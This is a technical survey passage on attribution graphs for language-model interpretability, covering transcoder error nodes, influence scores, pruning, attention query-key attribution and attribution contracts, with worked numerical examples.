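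Attribution graphs make the part of the network between two features linear. The slope is then the same wherever it is measured, so the first-order estimate is exact.

### Building the graph

The method of Ameisen and colleagues starts with one ordinary run of the model on one prompt. The researcher records the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and each MLP's inputs and outputs.

The researcher then replaces every MLP with transcoder features, whose only nonlinear step is the one that determines whether a feature is active and how strongly.

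The features don't reproduce the MLPs exactly. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, left a normalised error of 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token. So at each layer and token, the researcher subtracts the reconstruction from the MLP's true output and adds the difference back as an *error node*, a fixed vector specific to the prompt. With these error nodes, the rewritten model matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

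Next, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Heads still copy information between tokens, but where they attend no longer changes with the activations. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is now linear.

The last step is to compute the edges. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is the source's activation times a frozen-gradient weight:

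$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell} .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that one unit of the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. A per-layer transcoder feature writes at one layer only, so its sum has one term. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector from the source's token and layer $\ell$ to the target's token and layer, summing over all routes that avoid the MLPs. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and by $W_O W_V$. The frozen normalisation factors rescale the result.

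With the invented figures for "The dogs that the woman sees", the weight from the plural-noun feature to the plural-verb feature is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the edge is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual shortcut for computing these edges, which is to insert the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream, then backpropagate. An earlier node's edge to the target is the dot product of the resulting gradient with what the node wrote to the stream. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. The software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) by default starts from at most ten candidate next tokens and includes at most 7,500 feature nodes.

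The method also works with other dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B with per-layer transcoders, freezing the same parts.

### What an edge means

Edges start at token embeddings, features and error nodes, and end at features and outputs. Those into a feature add up to its *pre-activation*, the value it has before its threshold applies:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s \to t} + \text{bias}.$$

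This follows because the stream is a sum, so its dot product with $e_t$ splits into one term for each token embedding, active feature and error vector. In the example, the plural-noun feature contributes 3 and everything else on "dogs" contributes 1, for a total of 4. The bias term collects constants from the encoder, the decoders and the model. The dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues have no bias terms, and neither do those in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base.

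An edge of 3 therefore means that setting the source to zero would lower the target's pre-activation by 3 if all of the following kept their values from the original run:

- the text of the prompt
- every head's attention pattern, so the graph contains what heads copy but not why they attend where they do
- the normalisation denominators
- the error nodes
- every other active feature, including those between the source and the target
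- every inactive feature, which stays at zero.

In Pearl's terms, this is a natural direct effect for one prompt, with zero as the source's reference value. Unlike in a prediction test, near-duplicate features don't cancel each other out. If two plural-noun features are both active, each has its own edge, weighted in proportion to its output.

The same target may have quite different edges on another prompt, because activations and attention patterns change. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use these differences to group the inputs that activate a feature. They sample 100 such inputs, list the earlier features and heads that contributed on each, and group the inputs whose lists overlap. A feature that responds to several unrelated things can then get a separate description for each group.

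The frozen error nodes are the least natural item on the list. In the real model, changing the source may also change the part of an MLP's output that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, but the graph omits this influence because error nodes have no incoming edges. The omission can be large. Zhuo and colleagues report that in Qwen3-8B-Base, a dictionary with an equal number of active features in every layer left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Those are middle layers, where many mediators would be.

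Sometimes error nodes hide almost all of the computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace the refusal features back to what triggered them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of such a circuit depends on a part that nobody has interpreted.

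### Influence through several steps

A source may also affect a target through other features, so researchers need a way to combine edges into paths. Ameisen and colleagues use an influence matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into each target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (This $A$ has nothing to do with the attention pattern.) An entry of $A^2$ adds up all two-step paths between two nodes, an entry of $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

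$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

Take a small invented graph. Feature $b$ receives 1 from input $e$ and 3 from feature $a$. Output $t$ receives +3 from $a$ and −2 from $b$. There are no biases, so $b$ has activation 4 and $t$ has the value 1. The nonzero entries of $A$ are

$$A_{be} = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad A_{ba} = \tfrac{3}{4}, \quad A_{ta} = \tfrac{3}{5}, \quad A_{tb} = \tfrac{2}{5},$$

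and the influence of $a$ on $t$ is

$$B_{ta} = A_{ta} + A_{tb}A_{ba} = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9 .$$

There are now three different answers to how much $a$ matters to $t$.

| Quantity | Value | What happens to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge from $a$ to $t$ | 3 | stays at 4 |
| Fall in $t$ when $a$ is set to zero | 1.5 | drops from 4 to 1 |
| Unsigned influence of $a$ on $t$ | 0.9 | nothing changes; the path through $b$ counts as positive |

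The direct edge from $a$ to $t$ leaves out the effect of $a$ through $b$. If $b$ is allowed to change, removing $a$ lowers $t$ by 3 directly but also removes three quarters of the input to $b$, which was lowering $t$. The contribution of $b$ shrinks from −2 to −0.5, which raises $t$ by 1.5, so $t$ falls from 1 to −0.5. The influence score uses absolute values, which drop the minus sign, so it counts the path through $b$ as adding to the direct effect even though the path partly offsets that effect.

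The score is also a share, so multiplying every edge by ten would leave it at 0.9. If the edge from $b$ to $t$ were −4 instead of −2, the two routes would cancel exactly and removing $a$ would have no effect, yet the influence of $a$ would still be 0.86. The score is good for finding nodes that take part in a computation, but not for predicting which way the output will move, or whether it will move at all.

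Adding up signed paths gives the right answer of 1.5 here only because $b$ stays active. If $b$ needed an input of at least 2 to be active, removing $a$ would switch it off, and $t$ would fall by 1. Edges describe the model at one point, and an ablation can move it far enough from that point for features to switch on or off. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and check them by intervening in the original model.

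### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Suppose $a$ in the small graph receives 3 from $e$ and 1 from an error node. If we trace all influence on $t$ back to its starting points, 0.775 comes from the input and 0.225 from the error node. The *replacement score* is the input's share, 0.775.

The *completeness score* is a weighted average of the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. Nodes that influence the output more get more weight. Here $t$ and $b$ have shares of 1 and $a$ has a share of 0.75, so the score is 0.90. A path that begins at an error node and then passes through three features doesn't count towards the replacement score, but it counts partially towards the completeness score.

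Neither score measures how readable the graph is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph with all of the original MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1, since it would leave no error. Transcoders that match the model's output more closely also don't necessarily score better. In a multi-laboratory project introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to reproduce the model's predictions. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

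The same score names can also have different meanings. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, both scores count only the features that a user has grouped into a subgraph, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. These scores aren't comparable with those for a whole graph.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by the edge's share of its target's input times that target's influence, and keep 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the results were:

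| Influence threshold for nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores. The multi-laboratory project does the same by adding a removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token. Its results also suggest training a dictionary with five to ten times as many active features as are finally wanted and then pruning, because training directly for very few active features gave lower replacement scores at the same final size.

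Pruning can remove the node that explains an effect. In the small graph, $a$ and $e$ together have 73% of all influence, and adding $b$ takes the total to 90%, so the 80% rule in the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues removes $b$. The pruned graph has a single edge of +3 from $a$ to $t$, and it does not show that removing $a$ would lower $t$ by only 1.5. Its replacement score has dropped from 0.775 to 0.45, which is at least a sign that something is missing. A careful researcher will also check whether a link survives a different threshold.

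After pruning, people usually group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and all three promote the same later features. Grouping them makes the graph easier to read, but the edges between groups then depend partly on someone's judgement about which features belong together.

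### Features that are off

The standard graph contains only active features. An inactive source feature has zero activation, so all its outgoing edges are zero whatever its weights are. The graph also omits inactive target features, even if the model's answer depends on their being off.

In "She fed the dogs", the object feature suppresses the "plural subject" feature, which is therefore inactive and missing from the graph. A researcher who suspects this can add the "plural subject" feature by hand and compute its incoming edges in the usual way. The large negative edge from the object feature then shows the suppression.

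It is hard to know which of millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues faced this problem when they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku makes up facts. In that model, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find these features, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. The "plural subject" feature would qualify, because removing the object feature raises its input from −2 to 4.

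### The dictionary decides which mediators exist

A direct edge represents influence that passes through no other node, and the dictionary determines what counts as a node. For the same model on the Copenhagen analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Many effects that were indirect in one graph were direct in the other.

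Shorter paths also leave fewer chances for error nodes to enter. On a prompt about patent examiners, the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph had 0.78 and 0.37. Path length could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%, and if each step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. This arithmetic is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt. In the multi-laboratory project, CLTs also generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically higher.

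Even two dictionaries of the same type can supply different mediators. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single MLP neuron. In late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up more than half of all feature activations. Non-neuron features varied more between training runs. In one dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. Non-neuron features also poorly reproduced the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in its input to changes in its output. Paths through a graph depend on these slopes, so a path through neuron features is more trustworthy than one through other features.

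#### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Critics argued in 2026 that CLT training favors dictionaries that leave out intermediate steps. Suppose features in set A produce features in set B, which produce features in set C. A per-layer transcoder has to represent B, because C's layer reads it. A CLT can instead let the features in A also write directly to C's layer, without representing B, and this adds very little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Concatenating four decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. Methods that only limit the number of active features don't penalize extra decoder vectors at all.

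The critics demonstrated this on a two-layer network they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its graph therefore runs straight from the inputs to the answer, even though the real network can't compute the answer if the connection between its layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders kept the intermediate step.

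Evidence from real models is less direct. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas per-layer transcoders contributed about equally at every depth. When the model reached the word "sell" while reciting the MIT software licence, the per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Turning these features down changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Nobody knows the true circuit here, and the critics accept that the CLT might be right.

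Commenters questioned whether the toy result matters if a one-layer account gives the correct output for every input. One argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and asked for inputs outside the training set, such as values other than the two allowed ones, on which the CLT gives wrong outputs. The critics replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, just as one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school.

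A direct edge from A to C implies that C would still respond to A if everything between them were frozen. In the toy network it would not, so the edge is false even though every output is correct. The commenters' point is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it doesn't justify claiming a direct link.

It is still unclear how common the problem is. Another commenter tried penalising each layer's decoder vectors separately in CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, so the discount may not be the main cause. The dictionaries of Zhuo and colleagues show a milder pattern than the critics' theory might suggest. Their method lets a CLT distribute 360 active features per token freely over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low error warranted, and the last layer received only 0.9, partly because earlier features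 had already reconstructed the late layers' outputs. But the peak, 14.4, was in layer 16, so this CLT had not moved most of its active features to the early layers.

#### A test on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT graph with a circuit that researchers had already found by other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, with a cutoff that depends on the starting year.

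The CLT had 589,824 features, and its graph included some that promote larger numbers, but their roles differed from those of the neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" favoured numbers above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features were very narrow, with one contributing only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, and another favoured even numbers after odd ones.

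The graph therefore pointed to the right kind of computation but didn't recover the general rule. Goodfire selected all the features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might have removed some of the distractors. The heatmaps also measure each feature's effect on the output in isolation. An edge from one of the narrow features may be correct for 1711 and absent for 1745, so it can't support a claim about how the model compares years in general.

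### Edges that pass through the MLPs

Some graphs leave the original MLPs in place. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what training for long step-by-step reasoning had changed in a model. They kept the base model's MLPs and trained a small transcoder, called an adapter, beside each one to supply only the difference between its output and that of the reasoning model's MLP. The nodes of their graphs are the adapter features, the input tokens and the outputs. The base MLPs aren't nodes, so influence has to pass through them.

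To calculate it, Hu and colleagues use relevance propagation, a variant of gradient attribution that replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, treated as a constant. For example, given an input of 1, the common activation function SiLU outputs 0.73 but has a slope of 0.93. Multiplying the input by the slope would attribute 0.93 to the neuron, more than it produced, while using the ratio attributes exactly 0.73.

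This changes the meaning of an edge. If $b$ in the small graph were a neuron in a base MLP instead of a node, the edge from $a$ to $t$ would include the route through $b$, and its value would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 instead of 3. Both values are correct, but 3 is the effect with $b$ held fixed, while 1.5 includes the influence that passes through $b$. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare edges from the two types of graph as if both were direct effects.

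Hu and colleagues used such a graph to study why a reasoning model so often writes "Wait". On a competition problem, the model had found the correct answer, 70, yet its most likely next token was "Wait". The largest contributions to "Wait" came from adapter features that promote words of hesitation. Those features depended mostly on token embeddings and on features that respond to the formatting of the prompt. The graph had no meaningful edge from the "70", and no adapter feature that checked the answer or expressed doubt. Removing the two groups of features, about 2.5% of all adapter features, reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens.

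Hu and colleagues conclude only that the *changes* from reasoning training don't do any checking when the model hesitates. The base MLPs might, but the graph can't show it because whatever they compute is included in the edges.

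## Tracing influence between tokens

The edge of 3 from the plural-noun feature on "dogs" to the plural-verb feature on "sees" is based on the assumption that a head at "sees" would give "dogs" half of its attention however active the plural-noun feature was. This leaves out one of the two ways a feature can influence a later token through attention. A head can copy the feature to that token, but the feature can also change which tokens the head copies from, and the edge doesn't include that effect.

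### Copying and looking

For a single head, let $c_r$ be what the head would add to the target's input if it gave token $r$ all of its attention. In the earlier notation, $c_r = e^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_r$, where $e$ is the target's encoder vector. The head's actual contribution at position $t$ is an average of these amounts, weighted by attention:

$$h = \sum_r A_{t,r}\, c_r .$$

If the source is on token $s$, with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$, the product rule splits its effect into two parts:

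$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial z} = \underbrace{A_{t,s}\; e^{\top} W_O W_V\, d}_{\text{copying}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_r \frac{\partial A_{t,r}}{\partial z}\, c_r}_{\text{looking}} .$$

Freezing the attention pattern sets every $\partial A_{t,r}/\partial z$ to zero, so only the copying term remains. Multiplying this term by $z$ gives the head's share of the edge in an attribution graph.

The looking term has a simple form when the source is on an earlier token than the target, because the source then changes only the score of its own token. If one unit of the source changes that score by $\kappa$, the softmax gives

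$$\kappa\, A_{t,s}\,(c_s - h).$$

Extra attention to "dogs" reduces attention to other tokens, so it raises the target only to the extent that "dogs" contributes more to it than the head's current average. A source feature on the target's own token instead changes the query, which can shift the attention scores of all tokens.

In the running example, the head would contribute 8 if it attended only to "dogs", and it currently contributes 4. Removing the plural-noun feature cut the attention to "dogs" from 0.5 to 0.2, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.35. The copying term is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the looking term is 0.35 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.7. The frozen edge omits the looking term, which is almost half of the slope.

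Adding the looking term would not make the edge match the effect of removing the feature. The full slope times the activation of 4 is about 5.8, but removing the feature lowers the target's input by only 3.6. As the feature shrinks, each unit of attention to "dogs" adds less to the target's input, so losing that attention lowers the input less than the slope implies. With the attention pattern frozen, the slope times the activation and the effect of removal are both exactly 3.

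Researchers have mostly frozen the attention patterns, which makes the attribution exact for those patterns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to divide a feature's value among the tokens it came from. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same in a diffusion model that processes images and text together.

### Two graphs that miss the point

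Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that freezing made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and gave two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one example, the prompt mentions happy visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier "Sally" token have direct edges to the output "Sally" and to features that promote it. These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the model picked that token over all the others. The likely explanation is *induction*, in which an attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier "Aunt" and copies it. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a step backwards in this respect.

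The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to features on the letter B and on the tokens after it. It shows the letter being copied but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues searched separately and found three "correct answer" features on the right option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers suspected that the features made later heads attend to that option, an effect that a graph with frozen attention patterns can't include.

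In both cases the copying term is nearly the same whichever answer the model gives, so if the model had chosen C, the graph would have shown C being copied.

### Attribution to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues address this by decomposing the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, the score between a query token $t$ and a key token $s$ is a product of the two residual streams. If SAE features describe each stream, with a bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $\epsilon$, the score is

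$$S_{t,s} = \Big(\sum_i z_i d_i + b + \epsilon_t\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j z_j d_j + b + \epsilon_s\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over the features on the query token, $j$ over those on the key token, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. (A constant scale factor is left out.) Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of features,

$$z_i z_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j ,$$

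plus terms that involve a bias or an error. All the terms add up to the score exactly. The formula is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each side while the other stays the same.

This decomposition assigns credit to pairs of query and key features, because a key feature's effect on the score depends on what the query contains. If the query is fixed, a researcher can add up all the terms that involve the plural-noun feature and divide by its activation, which gives the $\kappa$ of 0.35 above. The number of terms is a practical difficulty, since 100 active features on each token make 10,000 pairs for one score in one head.

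A score is also not yet an attention share. The softmax compares tokens, so what matters is the difference between two scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{t,s}}{A_{t,r}} = S_{t,s} - S_{t,r}.$$

Raising every token's score equally doesn't change a head's attention weights. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) therefore decomposes the differences between tokens' scores rather than single scores. Explaining why a head attended to "dogs" requires specifying another token it might have attended to instead.

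#### Which heads carried the edge

A model has many attention heads, and explaining one head's attention pattern is useful only if that head carried the influence in question. The number of possible routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If influence can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip them all at each of ten layers, there are $13^{10}$ routes, or about 140 billion.

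Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side, but never through a chain of them. The share that head $k$ contributes, its *head loading*, is

$$z_s z_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} W_O^{k} W_V^{k}\, v_s\big)\,A^{k}_{t,s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the decoder vectors of the source and target. The pattern $A$ is still frozen here. The two calculations complement each other, since the loading says how much a head copied and the pair terms say why it looked there.

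As with other SAE features, edges through the MLPs may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. The loading also includes the target's own activation, so these edges are on a different scale from those of a transcoder graph.

Attributing influence between tokens to a single attention head is often a mistake. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features that attention carries from token to token. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

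### What the pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because "first name" features in the query match "title preceding name" features in the key, and they copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

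To test the second step, they changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores, leaving the copied content unchanged. This isolates the looking term, the reverse of what freezing does. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The edit had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the patterns of the remaining heads were frozen, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

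In the multiple-choice prompt, the key-side feature was "correct answer". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching query-side feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query's bias term also interacted with "correct answer", so these heads always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when a question calls for one. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

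That explains why the model attended to B, but leaves open how it determined that B was correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 and features for the end of the war mentioned in the question. Error nodes hide how the information travels between those tokens, so nobody has traced how the model identifies the right year.

A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow may be the clearest case for looking at attention heads. The model answers "Yes" when the question says "yellow" and "No" when it says "red". In both versions, the edges led back to rather generic features on "banana", with no obvious difference that would explain the opposite answers. But the edges were carried by different heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of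 these heads moved their attention and flipped the answer to "No".

A French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) gave a similar result. "Opposite" features in the query helped direct the heads that turn "small" into "large", and suppressing them made the model offer synonyms of "petit". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied an antonym prompt in a model trained to attend to few tokens. Five query-key connections carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output "small". The paper describes its findings as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues. "Opposite" features steered attention in both cases, but in the sparse model they acted mainly through the keys rather than the query.

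#### What remains unexplained

Competition between tokens is the largest gap. The pair terms exist for every token, including those the head ignored, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that mattered. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. The head could do this by giving the first kind higher scores, and analyzing one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal it.

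Token position can also affect attention. Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query-key product according to how far apart two tokens are. That information isn't in the residual stream, so it can't be attributed to any feature. If a text mentioned several aunts, their positions might determine which name the model repeats.

An explanation that works on one prompt may also misdescribe what an attention head does in general. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples of text on which the answer-selection head was most active. More generally, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Another head links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". It attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although the pair terms on individual examples suggest that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

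A head can also attend to a token because of information copied there from another token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest pair term matched an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature on "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The influence went from the charity's name, through "a", to "Ivory", so a researcher who traced it back only one step would have attributed it to "a".

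### When the model writes the text in between

All these calculations hold the text fixed. But if the model wrote part of the text, those words are mediators, and the researcher has to decide whether to hold them fixed or let the model generate them again.

Suppose a source feature affects the choice between "are" and "is", and turning it down lowers the probability of "are" from 0.9 to 0.7. A later target feature has activation 5 after "are" and 0 after "is". If the text keeps the original "are", turning the source down lowers the target's activation from 5 to 4.8, a direct effect of −0.2. If the model resamples the word, the target's average activation falls from 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to 0.7 × 4.8 = 3.36, a total effect of −1.14.

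Studies of written reasoning use both designs, usually with sentences in place of features. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) deletes one earlier step, keeps the others before the target step, and has the model rewrite only the target. The model always picks its most likely token, so chance can't cause a difference. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a sentence with one that has a different meaning and lets the model continue. The original sentence's influence on a later sentence is the probability that the later sentence's content appears after the original, minus the probability that it appears after the replacement.

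Deleting or inserting text by hand can leave the model with something it would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with choosing among continuations the model had sampled itself. With resampling, the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues count how many resamples it takes to eliminate the content and measure its effect only when it is fully absent.

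Researchers can also separate a hint's direct effect on a model's answer from its effect through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gave models a hint about the answer and treated their reasoning as the mediator. Pearl's natural direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the reasoning stays as the model would have written it without the hint. The natural indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning is what the model would have written with it. The indirect effect was appreciable even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so searching the text for the hint would have missed it.

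### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution should come with a statement of the question it answers. Here "features" are pieces of the input, such as prompt tokens, but the same choices arise for internal features. The contract has five elements, which spell SCOPE:

- **Score**: the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a probability
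- **Conditioning**: what stays fixed
- **Output**: the token or passage to explain
- **Process**: how the model generates its output
- **Eligible features**: what may receive credit.

A fixed item still takes part in the computation at its actual value, but the attribution method doesn't vary it. Nguyen distinguishes three contracts for models that generate text from left to right.

| Contract | Output | Eligible features | Text already generated |
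|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | one token | prompt and generated text | can receive credit |
| Prompt-conditioned | one token | prompt only | fixed |
| Span-level | a whole passage | prompt only | fixed |

When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the local contract assigns much of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. The prompt-conditioned contract assigns most of the credit to "black".

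Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading a local attribution as if it explained the role of the prompt. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the method attributes the fact mostly to the words the model had just written. The method compared the document with text that the document had helped to produce, so the result doesn't show that the document played no part.

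Restricting credit to the prompt doesn't fully solve this. If a sentence in the document led to the first wrong word, and that word led to the rest, an attribution that holds the first wrong word constant will miss the sentence's indirect influence. Finding that influence requires regenerating the text, which Nguyen treats as a separate contract and doesn't test.

#### How the choices changed the results

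Nguyen tested the contracts on OLMoE-1B-7B, using integrated gradients on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. Under the local contract, 29% of the total attribution went to the words the model generated, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to formatting tokens. Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, 56% of their top five tokens. Changing only the score, from a logit to a probability or its logarithm, had an effect of similar size.

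Another experiment tested *completeness*, meaning that the attributions add up to the total change in the output, as those from integrated gradients should. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The selection of experts can change abruptly as integrated gradients move from the reference input to the real one, and gradients don't capture abrupt changes. Nguyen compared letting the model reselect its experts at each step with keeping the selection from the real input. The table gives the median share of the output change that the attributions didn't account for, over 60 questions.

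| Integration steps | Experts reselected | Experts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Like freezing attention, fixing the selection of experts improves the sum but leaves out some influence, in this case an input's effect on which experts the model uses.

The ranking of tokens can still be useful when completeness is poor. With the experts reselected, deleting tokens in order of attribution changed the output more than deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested. The completeness error correlated only weakly with success on this test (−0.26). These results come from one attribution method and short answers, so the percentages may be quite different for long texts.

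### Influence between conversation turns

Token-by-token attribution becomes unwieldy in long conversations, because even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active features per layer, regardless of its length. Averaging obscures details about individual words, and the resulting features tend to describe the message as a whole. When a model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers, while ordinary per-token features responded to digits and arithmetic.

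An edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in another has the weight

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat d_A \cdot g_t\big).$$

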